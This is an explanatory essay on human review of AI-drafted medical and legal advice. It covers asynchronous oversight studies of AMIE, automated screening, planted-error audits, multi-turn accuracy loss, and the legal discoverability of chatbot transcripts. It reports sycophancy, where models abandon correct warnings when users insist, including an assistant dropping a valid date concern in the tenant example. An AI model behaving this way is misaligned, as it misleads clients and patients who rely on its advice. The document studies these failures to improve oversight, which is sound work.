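The table does not count good drafts that a reviewer makes worse. Seven such drafts a day would cancel everything the clinician gained by reading all 200. This happened in the most detailed test of asynchronous oversight so far.

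### Asynchronous oversight

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients but leaves all individual advice to a physician. The paper defines such advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation about treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle, that is tailored to the patient. The physician reviews the case later, so no physician has to be on duty during the interview.

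Suppose the dizzy patient used this system at midnight. Its dialogue agent would ask about his symptoms, history and medication until it could make a provisional list of diagnoses. It would then ask questions to tell those diagnoses apart, and might ask about vomiting at this stage. Finally, it would summarise what he had said, ask him to correct any mistakes, and tell him that a physician would receive the transcript.

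Patients ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may answer. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the agent detects advice specific to the patient, it rewrites the reply, making up to three attempts. For example, if a patient asks whether to stop taking his tablets, the system should tell him that the physician will answer that question.

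Another agent then writes a note in four parts, a format that doctors already use:

- what the patient reported;
- measurements and examination findings;
- the likely diagnosis and the alternatives;
- the plan.

It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees this on a single screen, which the researchers designed with help from ten outpatient doctors. The full transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The transcript is the most important safeguard, because a note that omits vomiting looks the same whether the patient denied it or nobody asked.

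Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient once with the AI system, once with one of 20 primary care physicians early in their careers, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like the AI system, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice and write the note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview, and independent physicians judged the results.

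| Result | AI system | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, by an automated rating | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Judges rated the whole reviewed consultation poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

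The AI system also asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians, but it still missed more than a third. Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing one of its cases than conducting a full text consultation, although the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study. A clinic that now handles such messages in a minute or two would save less time.

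The reviewing physicians contributed much less than the interview did. Their edits improved the AI system's diagnoses in only about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The edits improved its follow-up recommendations but tended to worsen its choice of tests. The judges thought the physicians had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. In interviews, some reviewers said they wanted an easier way to contact the patient directly. Reviewing the system's long notes also took considerable effort.

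Some of these edits may have been better than the scores suggest, because adding a warning to seek urgent help does not raise a score for diagnostic accuracy. Physicians also consistently corrected the invented or wrongly recorded details they found in the notes. Still, the trial provides much stronger evidence for letting the system interview patients than for the value of the later review. The researchers, all employees of Google's parent company, caution against using the trial to rank clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working. The actors followed scripts, and everyone communicated by text.

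### With real patients

Google's later study with real patients used a different kind of oversight, in which a physician watched each conversation live through screen sharing and could stop it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version of AMIE also suggested possible diagnoses to the patient. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, but they commented three times, to check for symptoms of a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

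These results are reassuring about the conversations, although 100 patients are too few to rule out a rare disaster, and the clinic had already screened out emergencies. They provide little evidence about asynchronous oversight. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that Google explored that approach in its simulated consultations. Live supervision doesn't save physicians' time, since one doctor watched the chat and another clinician then saw the patient.

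Review can also fail because clinicians have no chance to read what they are meant to review. In the study, they were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they had not had a chance to read either. Staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. These patients still saw a clinician who could ask them questions. With asynchronous review there would be no such appointment, so a clinician who had not read the transcript would be approving the advice without checking it.

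Some companies already use related arrangements. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, an American online clinic whose chatbot interviews the patient before a clinician reads the transcript and talks to the patient. At the French company Alan, a general practitioner has to rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, so a doctor must always be available. Stronger evidence may come from a randomised study of Google's system with the American provider Included Health, which will compare AI in online care with standard practice for real patients. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the study in February, and Google has since launched it.

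### Changing how the reviewer works

Writing down her own answer before opening the model's draft would force a clinician to think about the case independently, but it is less clear that this leads to better decisions. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, and they abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the model's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis than those who wrote their own first.

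The format of the model's output may matter as much as the order. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through difficult cases. Left to themselves, the clinicians mostly used a model to look up facts or confirm what they already thought. They engaged more critically when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note, or displayed its reasoning visually. The study is small and did not measure whether the clinicians caught more errors.

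One clear benefit of deciding first is that it leaves a record of how often the reviewer changes her mind and in which direction. But it takes nearly as long as working without a model, so it suits a few serious decisions better than 200 routine messages.

Most clinics and firms will want to match the amount of review to the risk. A clinic might use four tiers. For appointment reminders and general leaflets, someone approves the template once. For summaries of a patient's record, a clinician confirms the content before using it. For advice about one patient's treatment, a clinician reads the full exchange, and the clinic tests the tool before using it and monitors it afterwards. The clinic would not let a model prescribe or diagnose on its own without regulatory approval and strong evidence from trials.

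The clinic should sort messages into tiers by the decision the patient is asking for. Any question about stopping a prescribed drug would then go into the tier for individual treatment, however mild the symptoms sound. Sorting by how serious a message looks would fail the dizzy patient, whose message seems routine because it doesn't mention the vomiting.

Reviewers can also concentrate on certain parts of a document. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should Humans Step In?* with up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. When the researchers added human judgements on only three aspects, they could predict the paper's overall score about as well as with human judgements on all ten. Human judgements helped most on aspects where the model's scores did not track human opinion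 and where human opinion affected the result. The same three aspects worked for every paper, which suggests a short fixed checklist could be enough.

That result may not apply to law or medicine. Another language model had extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and the researchers think their error figures are optimistic. A paper's average score also doesn't reveal the single fatal mistake that a lawyer or doctor most needs to find. The principle is still sensible, and the tenant's lawyer should spend little time on the memo's grammar and a lot on whether its authorities apply to the tenancy and what it leaves out.

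A second reviewer would help most if the two reviewers missed different errors. If each independently missed a third of the errors, only one error in nine would get past both. In the clinic's case, about one bad draft a day would reach a patient instead of three or four, but the second review would take more than 13 hours of reading. Radiologists have long used double reading, and Vedadi and colleagues cite evidence that it improves accuracy but adds considerably to the workload.

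The benefit of a second reader is likely to be smaller in practice, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot and the second reader may trust the first. In the Alabama and Haringey cases, a senior lawyer's involvement added no real check on the citations. The second reader should therefore start from the client's question and the source documents, without seeing the first reader's conclusion. A clinic can also save its extra reviewers for difficult questions. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, sends questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

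Adding reviewers will not help if none of them has time to think. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. At two minutes per draft, a reviewer would read 15 drafts in that time, and on the assumptions above those would contain less than one error on average. The clinic's 200 drafts would fill more than 13 such sittings. A clinic could limit the number of drafts per sitting, schedule the work away from appointments, and let the backlog grow when a case needs longer. Time alone is not enough, though, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had about 12 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice.

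### Letting software check first

Software is good at checking whether a citation exists. A firm could hold a memo back from the lawyer until a program had found every cited decision in a legal database and attached the text. This check would cost little and would have prevented most of the well-known court cases about invented citations.

A program that also assesses whether a decision supports the claim is less reliable, as tests by Liu and colleagues showed. A successful check could also make the lawyer too confident, as apparently supportive passages did with Chanda's physicians. The firm should therefore label the result "this decision exists" rather than show a green tick, which might suggest that someone has verified the legal point.

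A second language model can look for a wider range of problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used one model to assess medical output from another system. Where researchers compared the judging model with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied greatly between tasks. Judging models can favour long answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from related models. They can also miss the same errors as the model they are checking. A clinic should therefore use a different developer's model as the judge, give it the relevant guideline, and compare its judgements with those of clinicians on the clinic's own messages.

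The largest example of such flagging in everyday legal or medical practice comes from Grow Therapy, an American company whose AI coach talks to clients between therapy sessions. Scult and colleagues report on about 350,000 conversations over ten months. One model writes the coach's replies while another checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and alerts the therapist. A third model scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians read the safety alerts, many of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of the rest.

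Clinicians confirmed a quality problem about four times as often in the conversations the model had flagged as in the others. The flags are therefore useful, but probably not good enough to replace reading everything. If the model flagged a quarter of the clinic's 200 drafts and errors were four times as common among them, the flagged drafts would contain only about 5.7 of the ten errors. Even a perfect reviewer who read only those drafts would miss more than four of the errors. Grow Therapy's figures concern the quality of coaching, so they are only a rough guide to medical advice.

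Only the random sample can show what the flags miss. The reviewers also found patterns that nobody would see in a single conversation. The safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and the coach too readily took clients' side in conflicts with other people. The company changed the alert threshold and shortened the coach's memory of earlier conversations, and reports that both changes helped. Most of this review happens after the client has read the replies, so it protects future clients better than current ones. Three of the five researchers work for the company and a fourth advises it. They do not report how many serious problems the system missed.

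### Measuring whether reviewers are paying attention

With any of these arrangements, a clinic still can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss, because unnoticed errors aren't recorded. It can estimate the number by planting errors and seeing how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, and Biro's experiment also used planted errors.

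Suppose the clinic adds four faulty drafts to the 200 it reviews each day, which takes about eight extra minutes. After 20 working days, the reviewers will have seen 80 of the added drafts. If they catch 54, the clinic can estimate their detection rate at 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 78%. That would be precise enough to show whether a new screen or a lower daily limit made a large difference.

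The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A clinic that plants only wrong doses won't learn whether reviewers notice missing questions, so some drafts should be accurate but based on an interview that left out something important. The software must also prevent anyone from sending a planted draft to a patient. Reviewers may catch more errors because they know that tests are coming, which is useful as long as the tests continue. Managers should use the results mainly to judge how review is arranged. If they punish individuals for low scores, reviewers may start to reject good drafts to be safe, so the clinic should also count how many good drafts are rejected.

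### Four loops

The person who reads the draft can't fix an interview that had no question about vomiting, or a schedule that allows 30 seconds per message. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for specialists in health information, has proposed spreading human oversight across four "loops". Its *Proposed Policy Positions* describes them as follows. The examples, from the dizzy patient's case, are added here.

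- The design loop brings clinicians and patients into building and refining the tool. A nurse might insist that it ask anyone with dizziness about vomiting and fluid intake.
- The clinical loop is the usual human in the loop, where a clinician interprets the output and accepts, changes or overrides it.
- The governance loop decides which tools the organisation uses, where, and on what evidence. A committee might forbid the tool to draft replies about stopping a drug until the clinic has tested it.
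- The learning loop monitors the tool after it goes into use. Someone checks samples, looks for groups of patients who get worse advice, and tests the tool again when the developer changes the model.

AMIA wants more human oversight where the potential harm is greater, and the strictest regulation for systems that act without a clinician. It also says that humans, not only a second AI, should review a system's explanations and documentation. In a chart accompanying its proposal, AMIA warns that a human "check" is not enough.

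The proposal answers much of the *BMJ* critique because it gives duties to people who can change the tool and the working conditions. But under it, a committee can still approve a tool and leave the clinician to deal with the consequences, so each loop needs a named person with the power to stop the tool. For example, whoever runs the learning loop should be able to suspend the drafting of medication replies on the day a serious pattern of errors appears, without waiting for the next committee meeting.

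### From research memo to filing

A law firm could adapt these ideas to the tenant's case. The arrangement below combines lawyers' existing duties with the medical designs, and it would need testing before a firm relied on it.

| Point in the work | What happens | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The website assistant collects the lease, the notice and the landlord's reasons. It gives no advice on her case and asks her to confirm a summary | A paralegal, if a fact or document is missing |
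| Research memo | A model drafts the memo, and software looks up every citation | The firm's librarian, if the software cannot find a decision |
| Legal review | A lawyer reads the authorities and the intake transcript, and searches separately for newer law | That lawyer, if the law does not support the memo or she needs more time |
| Advice | The lawyer explains the options, and the tenant chooses whether to fight or bargain | The lawyer, if the advice is unsound, or the tenant, if it does not serve her aims |
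| Draft filing | A colleague who has not seen the memo reads the draft as the landlord's lawyer would | That colleague, until the drafter answers the objections |
| Signature | The signing lawyer reads every cited case | The signer, whose refusal no partner may overrule |
| After filing | Anyone who finds an error reports it, and the signer promptly corrects it with the court | The partner responsible for AI, who may suspend the tool across the firm |

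The intake works like asynchronous oversight, since the tenant can describe her problem at midnight and the lawyer can later edit the draft advice, approve it or phone her. The lawyer needs the transcript as well as the memo, because the memo may leave out something the tenant mentioned, such as a second notice. Keeping the transcript raises confidentiality questions.

Junior staff need the authority to stop the work. In the Haringey case, the paralegal sent the reply that his supervisor had approved. With that authority, he could have held it back until someone produced the missing decisions. The firm also needs an internal deadline a few days before the court's so that the signer, unlike the local counsel in Delaware, doesn't receive the brief at the last minute.

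If wrong advice led the tenant to move out, nobody would draft a filing, so the colleague who reads as an opponent would never see the advice. When a client could lose her home because of the advice, the firm should have that colleague argue against the letter before the client acts on it. This might add an hour to a case that already brings in little money, and many firms would have to absorb the cost or limit the extra reading to advice whose effects a client cannot easily undo.

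## Who should read and keep the conversation behind the advice?

Reading the intake transcript as well as the memo is worthwhile for a lawyer, because the conversation can contain faults that don't show in the resulting advice. This holds despite two drawbacks: reading the transcript takes time, and an opponent or a court may ask for it once the firm has stored it.

### A sound memo from a faulty conversation

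Suppose local law requires thirty days' notice for tenants who have lived in their home for less than a year and sixty days for those who have lived there longer. A tenant tells a law firm's website assistant that she has received thirty days' notice and assumes she will have to leave. The assistant asks when her tenancy began. She checks her lease and answers March, seven months ago. The assistant replies that thirty days seems to be enough, but suggests checking the date she moved in. She repeats that the lease says March, so the assistant apologises and drops the point. Later, while complaining about the heating, she mentions that it also failed the winter before last, which suggests that she has lived there for more than a year and may be entitled to sixty days' notice.

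The memo gives March as the start of the tenancy, cites the right statute, counts seven months correctly and concludes that the notice is valid. A lawyer who opens the statute will find that it matches the memo. But the tenant has lived there for three years, and in March she signed a new lease with a new owner. She is therefore entitled to sixty days, so the notice is defective and the memo's advice is wrong.

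Nobody established when she moved in. Her first message suggested the answer, but the assistant mistook the lease date for her move-in date and withdrew its one useful warning when she objected. None of this appears in the memo. Asking her to confirm a summary would not have helped, because she believed March was right. A lawyer who read the transcript might notice the remark about the heating and ask how long she had lived there.

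A transcript can't supply a fact that nobody mentioned, such as the dizzy patient's vomiting, but it does show which questions nobody asked.

### Accuracy over many turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when they receive the facts gradually. They took 600 tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. Fifteen models received either the whole task at once or at most one piece per message, with another model playing the user.

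In one problem, the task is to work out how long Jay needs to end up with 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the detail about melting will give three hours. The right answer is five, because eight melt each hour and he gains only 12. The melting, like the tenant's move-in date, is a later fact that changes the answer.

Every model did worse on every task when the facts came gradually, by an average of 39%. Models that received all the pieces in a single list kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording did not explain the loss. The researchers also tried repeating the facts, using two models on four of the tasks.

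| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, then a final message restating them all | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Restating everything at the end recovered only about half of GPT-4o's loss, because its earlier answers were still in the conversation. A lawyer who has established the facts through a long chat should therefore put them all in one message in a new conversation and compare the two answers.

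The models also became erratic when they received the facts gradually. Over ten attempts at the same task, a model's best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average. A clinician who tries a chatbot three times and likes the results may have seen three good runs. Laban and colleagues identified several causes, including answering too early, filling gaps with assumptions and relying on earlier wrong answers.

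None of the tasks involved legal or medical advice, and the models are now old. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test in September with five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss varied greatly by task and model, and a model that did well when given all the facts at once did not necessarily do well in a conversation. In 977 of 2,989 pairs of results (about a third), the result was clearly worse when the facts came gradually.

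Li and colleagues then replaced the model's own earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer again. Replacing all of them raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried replacing one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had clearly gone wrong. In 63.7% of those conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of the gain may come from giving the model another try, but in a check on one model, the replacements helped more than a plain rerun. A reviewer with little time should therefore look for the first reply in which the model committed to an answer.

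Researchers disagree about why the loss occurs and how long it will last. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to misread intentions rather than a lack of ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, though they wrote in May that even frontier models still showed the gap. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants that work with images and text, found that GPT-5's performance stayed nearly stable as conversations changed, while Claude Haiku 4.5's declined. A firm can't assume that its product has the problem or that it doesn't, so it should test the product by giving it the firm's own past cases in pieces.

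The length of a chat is an imperfect warning sign of failure. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) attributes many failures more to interdependent facts spread across messages than to length. Corrections are especially risky. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that frontier models sometimes keep relying on earlier content that no longer applies. Even if the tenant had corrected the date herself, the assistant might have kept using the March date.

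### Giving way to the user

Models also agree with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found it in 6.99% of replies to medical questions in conversations of several turns, compared with 2.53% in single exchanges. The rate in the longer conversations ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which models went along with false medical information up to 100% of the time when users insisted on it. The choice of model and the way users push back make a large difference.

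A model may be right to change its answer, just as a good doctor changes her mind when she learns something new. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) points out that some earlier studies could not tell whether a model was responding to the patient's belief, to new clinical information or just to disagreement. A reviewer can often tell from the transcript. When the model's advice changes, she should look at the message just before the change. A new fact in that message may justify the change, but if the message contains only insistence, as when the tenant repeated that the lease said March, she should look again at the earlier advice.

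### Three kinds of monitoring

A clinic can have the reviewing professional read a conversation before deciding, have someone else audit a sample afterwards, or have software screen every conversation and alert a person. Suppose its chatbot has 200 conversations a day, and 50 of them concern an individual patient's treatment.

| | Reading before deciding | Auditing a sample | Automatic screening |
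|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The clinician who will approve the advice | A clinician who did not handle the case | Software, with a clinician on duty |
| Trigger | Advice about this patient's treatment | Random selection, plus conversations with warning signs | Signs of danger in any message |
| Daily workload | 50 transcripts at three minutes each, or two and a half hours | Five transcripts at ten minutes each, or 50 minutes | About four alerts at ten minutes each, or 40 minutes |
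| After a problem | Ask the missing question and correct the advice before it goes out | Contact the patient, look for similar cases and fix or suspend the tool | Pause the chat, show emergency contacts and telephone the patient |

A clinic can correct a piece of advice before the patient receives it only by reading the conversation before deciding. This takes the most time of the three approaches, so the clinic has to reserve it for important decisions.

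Auditing is better at finding repeated faults. An auditor who reads five random transcripts a day will read 100 in a month of 20 working days. If the chatbot mishandles 3% of conversations, the auditor has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If it mishandles one in a thousand, the chance is below 10%, though four patients a month would still receive bad advice. The auditor should therefore also read conversations in which the user corrected a fact or the model changed its answer after an objection, and record those results separately so that they do not distort the error rate estimated from the random sample.

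Of the three, only screening can respond while the patient is still typing. The figure of four alerts assumes that one conversation in 500 contains an emergency, and that the software catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About one alert in 12 would then be real, and staff who make 11 unnecessary calls for each useful one may start to delay calling. The software would also miss about ten emergencies in a year of 250 working days. It would rarely catch a fault like the one in the tenant's chat, because nothing she wrote sounds dangerous.

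### Does access create a duty to read?

A patient who types that he has had chest pain since lunch may assume that somebody at the clinic will read the message. If nobody reads it until Monday, his family may ask why the clinic had the message but did nothing.

American courts do not yet appear to have decided whether access to a chatbot's transcripts creates a duty to read them. They would probably apply ordinary negligence law and ask what a reasonable professional would have done. Courts generally expect a doctor who orders a test to follow up the result, but do not expect her to search every database she could open. A duty to read a transcript therefore seems more likely if the clinic invited the patient to use the chatbot, told him that a clinician would review the exchange, or sent the transcript to the doctor's work queue than if he used his own app and gave her permission to look.

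A duty to read every message immediately would be unworkable and might lead clinics to give up access to the conversations, which would make patients less safe. But before patients start typing, a clinic that runs the chatbot can tell them when someone will read their messages and what to do in an emergency. Such a disclaimer offers weaker protection if the chatbot then responds as though care were available all night.

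An alert is evidence that the clinic had notice of the danger. A clinic that installs screening software but leaves the alerts unread overnight may therefore be worse off in court than one that never installed it, and its patients are no safer. A clinic should not switch on alerts until it has someone to answer them.

A conversation may also show signs of danger to other people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Other states' rules vary, and some permit a warning without requiring one. Federal health privacy rules allow disclosure to prevent a serious and imminent threat. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death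 or substantial bodily harm, and a few states require them to do so.

A law firm should screen chats for deadlines as carefully as a clinic screens for chest pain, because a deadline may be the most common danger sign in legal chats. Tenants in some American states have only days to respond to an eviction lawsuit. If a tenant mentions that court papers have arrived and nobody reads the chat for a week, she could lose her home by default.

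### Can an opponent demand the conversation?

Two American doctrines may keep a legal conversation from the other side. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to obtain or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on strategy. An opponent who shows substantial need can sometimes obtain less sensitive material of this kind.

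After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Bradley Heppner, a business executive charged with fraud, decided on his own to use Claude to outline his defence. He later shared the exchanges with his lawyers. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected the documents.

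Heppner's conversations with Claude were not communications with counsel, because Claude is not a lawyer. They were not confidential, because the privacy policy he had accepted allowed Anthropic to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He had also acted on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Passing the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because his lawyers had not requested them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

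Rakoff left open whether privilege could have applied if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. In that case, he wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a professional working as the lawyer's agent, whose communications can be privileged.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision, federal magistrate judge Anthony Patti ruled the other way in Michigan. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI. Patti denied the demand. He reasoned that a person gives up work-product protection by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one, and that programs such as ChatGPT are "tools, not persons". This was only one of his reasons, as he also found the demand late, irrelevant and disproportionate.

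The two decisions are fairly easy to reconcile, because Warner was preparing her own case, much as a lawyer would, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes *Heppner* as holding that sharing material with an AI tool waives work-product protection. But Rakoff's stated reason for denying that protection was that the documents were never work product. He did find that Heppner had waived privilege over anything he learned from his lawyers and typed into Claude.

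Later courts have mostly asked who wrote the prompts and why. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado magistrate judge protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), Justice Rhonda Fischer followed *Morgan* and quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's chats. A Massachusetts judge followed *Heppner* and denied work product protection to a represented plaintiff who had his girlfriend run loan documents through ChatGPT without his lawyer's involvement (Berkman, 2026, *Massachusetts court rejects work product protection for AI documents by girlfriend*).

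Texas has gone further in protecting clients. In *Tate Group*, its business court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a company's principal who was neither a lawyer nor representing himself. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) explains that the Texas rule expressly covers material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. The court still ordered the company to disclose which documents obtained in the lawsuit it had given to ChatGPT.

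Lawyers' own prompts have the strongest protection from disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) cites two California decisions that treated these prompts as records of a lawyer's thinking, which opponents can almost never obtain.

Expert witnesses have much less protection, which matters to doctors because they often act as experts. In a pollution case against Shell, a historian's research assistant used GPT-4o to select the documents the historian would review. A federal judge in Connecticut ruled in November 2026 that the prompts were part of the basis for the historian's opinions, so her side had to disclose them. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), nobody had kept a complete record of them. A doctor who uses a model to sort a patient's records before testifying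 should save every prompt.

The tenant's conversation with the firm's assistant should have a much better claim to privilege than Heppner's exchanges. She was seeking advice from a law firm, which had chosen the tool, and the firm's contract with the developer could require confidentiality. If she had asked ChatGPT first, forwarding that chat to the firm would not make it privileged under Rakoff's reasoning. The firm should therefore tell clients at the outset not to discuss their case with a consumer chatbot.

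A firm can also use the terms required in *Morgan* as a checklist for its contract with an AI provider, although the judge was deciding which tools could handle confidential documents from the lawsuit. Arnold & Porter reports that the contract had to bar the provider from training on the material or disclosing it to others, except where the service required disclosure and the recipient accepted equivalent limits. The provider also had to delete the material on request, and the party using the tool had to keep written proof of these terms.

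### When a chat becomes a health record

The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to most health care providers, to insurers and to companies that handle patient information for them. It gives patients a right to see records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. If the clinic's chatbot interviews the dizzy patient and a clinician relies on the transcript, the patient almost certainly has a right to see it, whatever the clinic calls it. He could ask for a copy and discover that nobody had asked about vomiting.

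Other conversations are harder to classify. A printout from the patient's own chatbot becomes part of his record when the clinician files it or bases a decision on it. If the clinician asks a model for the usual dose of a drug without mentioning the patient, the exchange is more like consulting a reference book. If she describes his case and adopts the answer, the clinic has good reason to keep the exchange, because otherwise nobody could later reconstruct how she decided. HIPAA doesn't specify how long medical records must be kept, but state laws usually do, commonly five to ten years for adults.

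HIPAA protects less than many patients think. It generally doesn't cover a consumer chatbot that the patient uses on his own, even if he pastes in his whole chart. HIPAA also permits disclosure under a court order, and patients cannot sue under it. Some states provide additional protection. For example, Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 lets consumers sue over misuse of health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that break their privacy promises.

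The same split affects training. A developer that handles chats for a clinic may use identifiable patient information only as its contract and HIPAA allow, which generally rules out training its own products on it without the patient's authorisation. HIPAA no longer applies once someone has removed the identifying details to its standard, but that is hard to do reliably with conversations, in which people mention their employer, their town and an unusual illness in the same sentence. For consumer products, whether the developer can train on chats depends largely on its own terms. The policy in *Heppner* allowed training, while OpenAI said when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 that it would not train its foundation models on conversations there. Such a promise is useful, but a company can change its terms for future chats.

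### Logs that others keep

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Developers and deploying organisations must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties will take effect with the Act's other delayed rules for high-risk systems. The logs must help people trace risks and monitor the system, but they may not need to include every word of a conversation. Data protection law discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary.

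Six months is too short a time to keep transcripts, because a malpractice claim may arrive years after the advice. A hospital that deleted them after six months could meet the AI Act's minimum requirement and still breach medical-records law. It would also lose the evidence of what its doctor had read.

A court can also override a developer's deletion policy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with a zero-retention agreement, and the general duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Rakoff cited a January 2026 ruling in that litigation to support the view that users lack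 substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform that keeps them in the normal course of business.

Such logs increasingly become evidence in court. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report calling chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". A firm or clinic can reduce the risk by buying a service that keeps no copy and storing the transcript itself. The firm or clinic then controls the only full record, and must stop routinely deleting anything relevant as soon as it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit.

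### Proving that review took place

A ticked box marked "reviewed" shows only that someone ticked it. A useful record would let another professional see what the reviewer had in front of her and what she did with it:

- the full conversation, including corrections, and the version of the model and instructions in use;
- who opened the transcript, and when;
- what she checked outside it, such as a telephone call or a statute;
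- what she changed or accepted, with a short reason;
- the advice as the client or patient received it;
- any alert, who answered it, and how quickly.

In the tenant's case, the note could be short: "Read transcript. Phoned client, who moved in three years ago. Sixty days required, so notice defective. Memo's conclusion reversed." This takes less than a minute to write and proves far more than a ticked box. A clinic should ask a doctor for a reason when she agrees with the tool as well as when she disagrees, because unexamined agreement is the greater danger.

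These records can also help the person suing. If the dizzy patient's lawyer obtains them, the lawyer may be able to show that the clinician had a 900-word transcript open for only 14 seconds, or that three monthly audits had found the same missing question and nobody had fixed it. Hospital record systems already log when staff open and edit a chart, so adding a more flattering note after the injury would probably hurt the defense.

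Audits have some legal protection. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 can keep analyses that a provider prepares for a registered patient safety organisation out of most lawsuits, and many states protect peer review. Neither protects the original transcript or the patient's chart. Privilege may let a law firm withhold its notes from the landlord, but the firm generally can't use that privilege to withhold them from the tenant if she sues it for bad advice.

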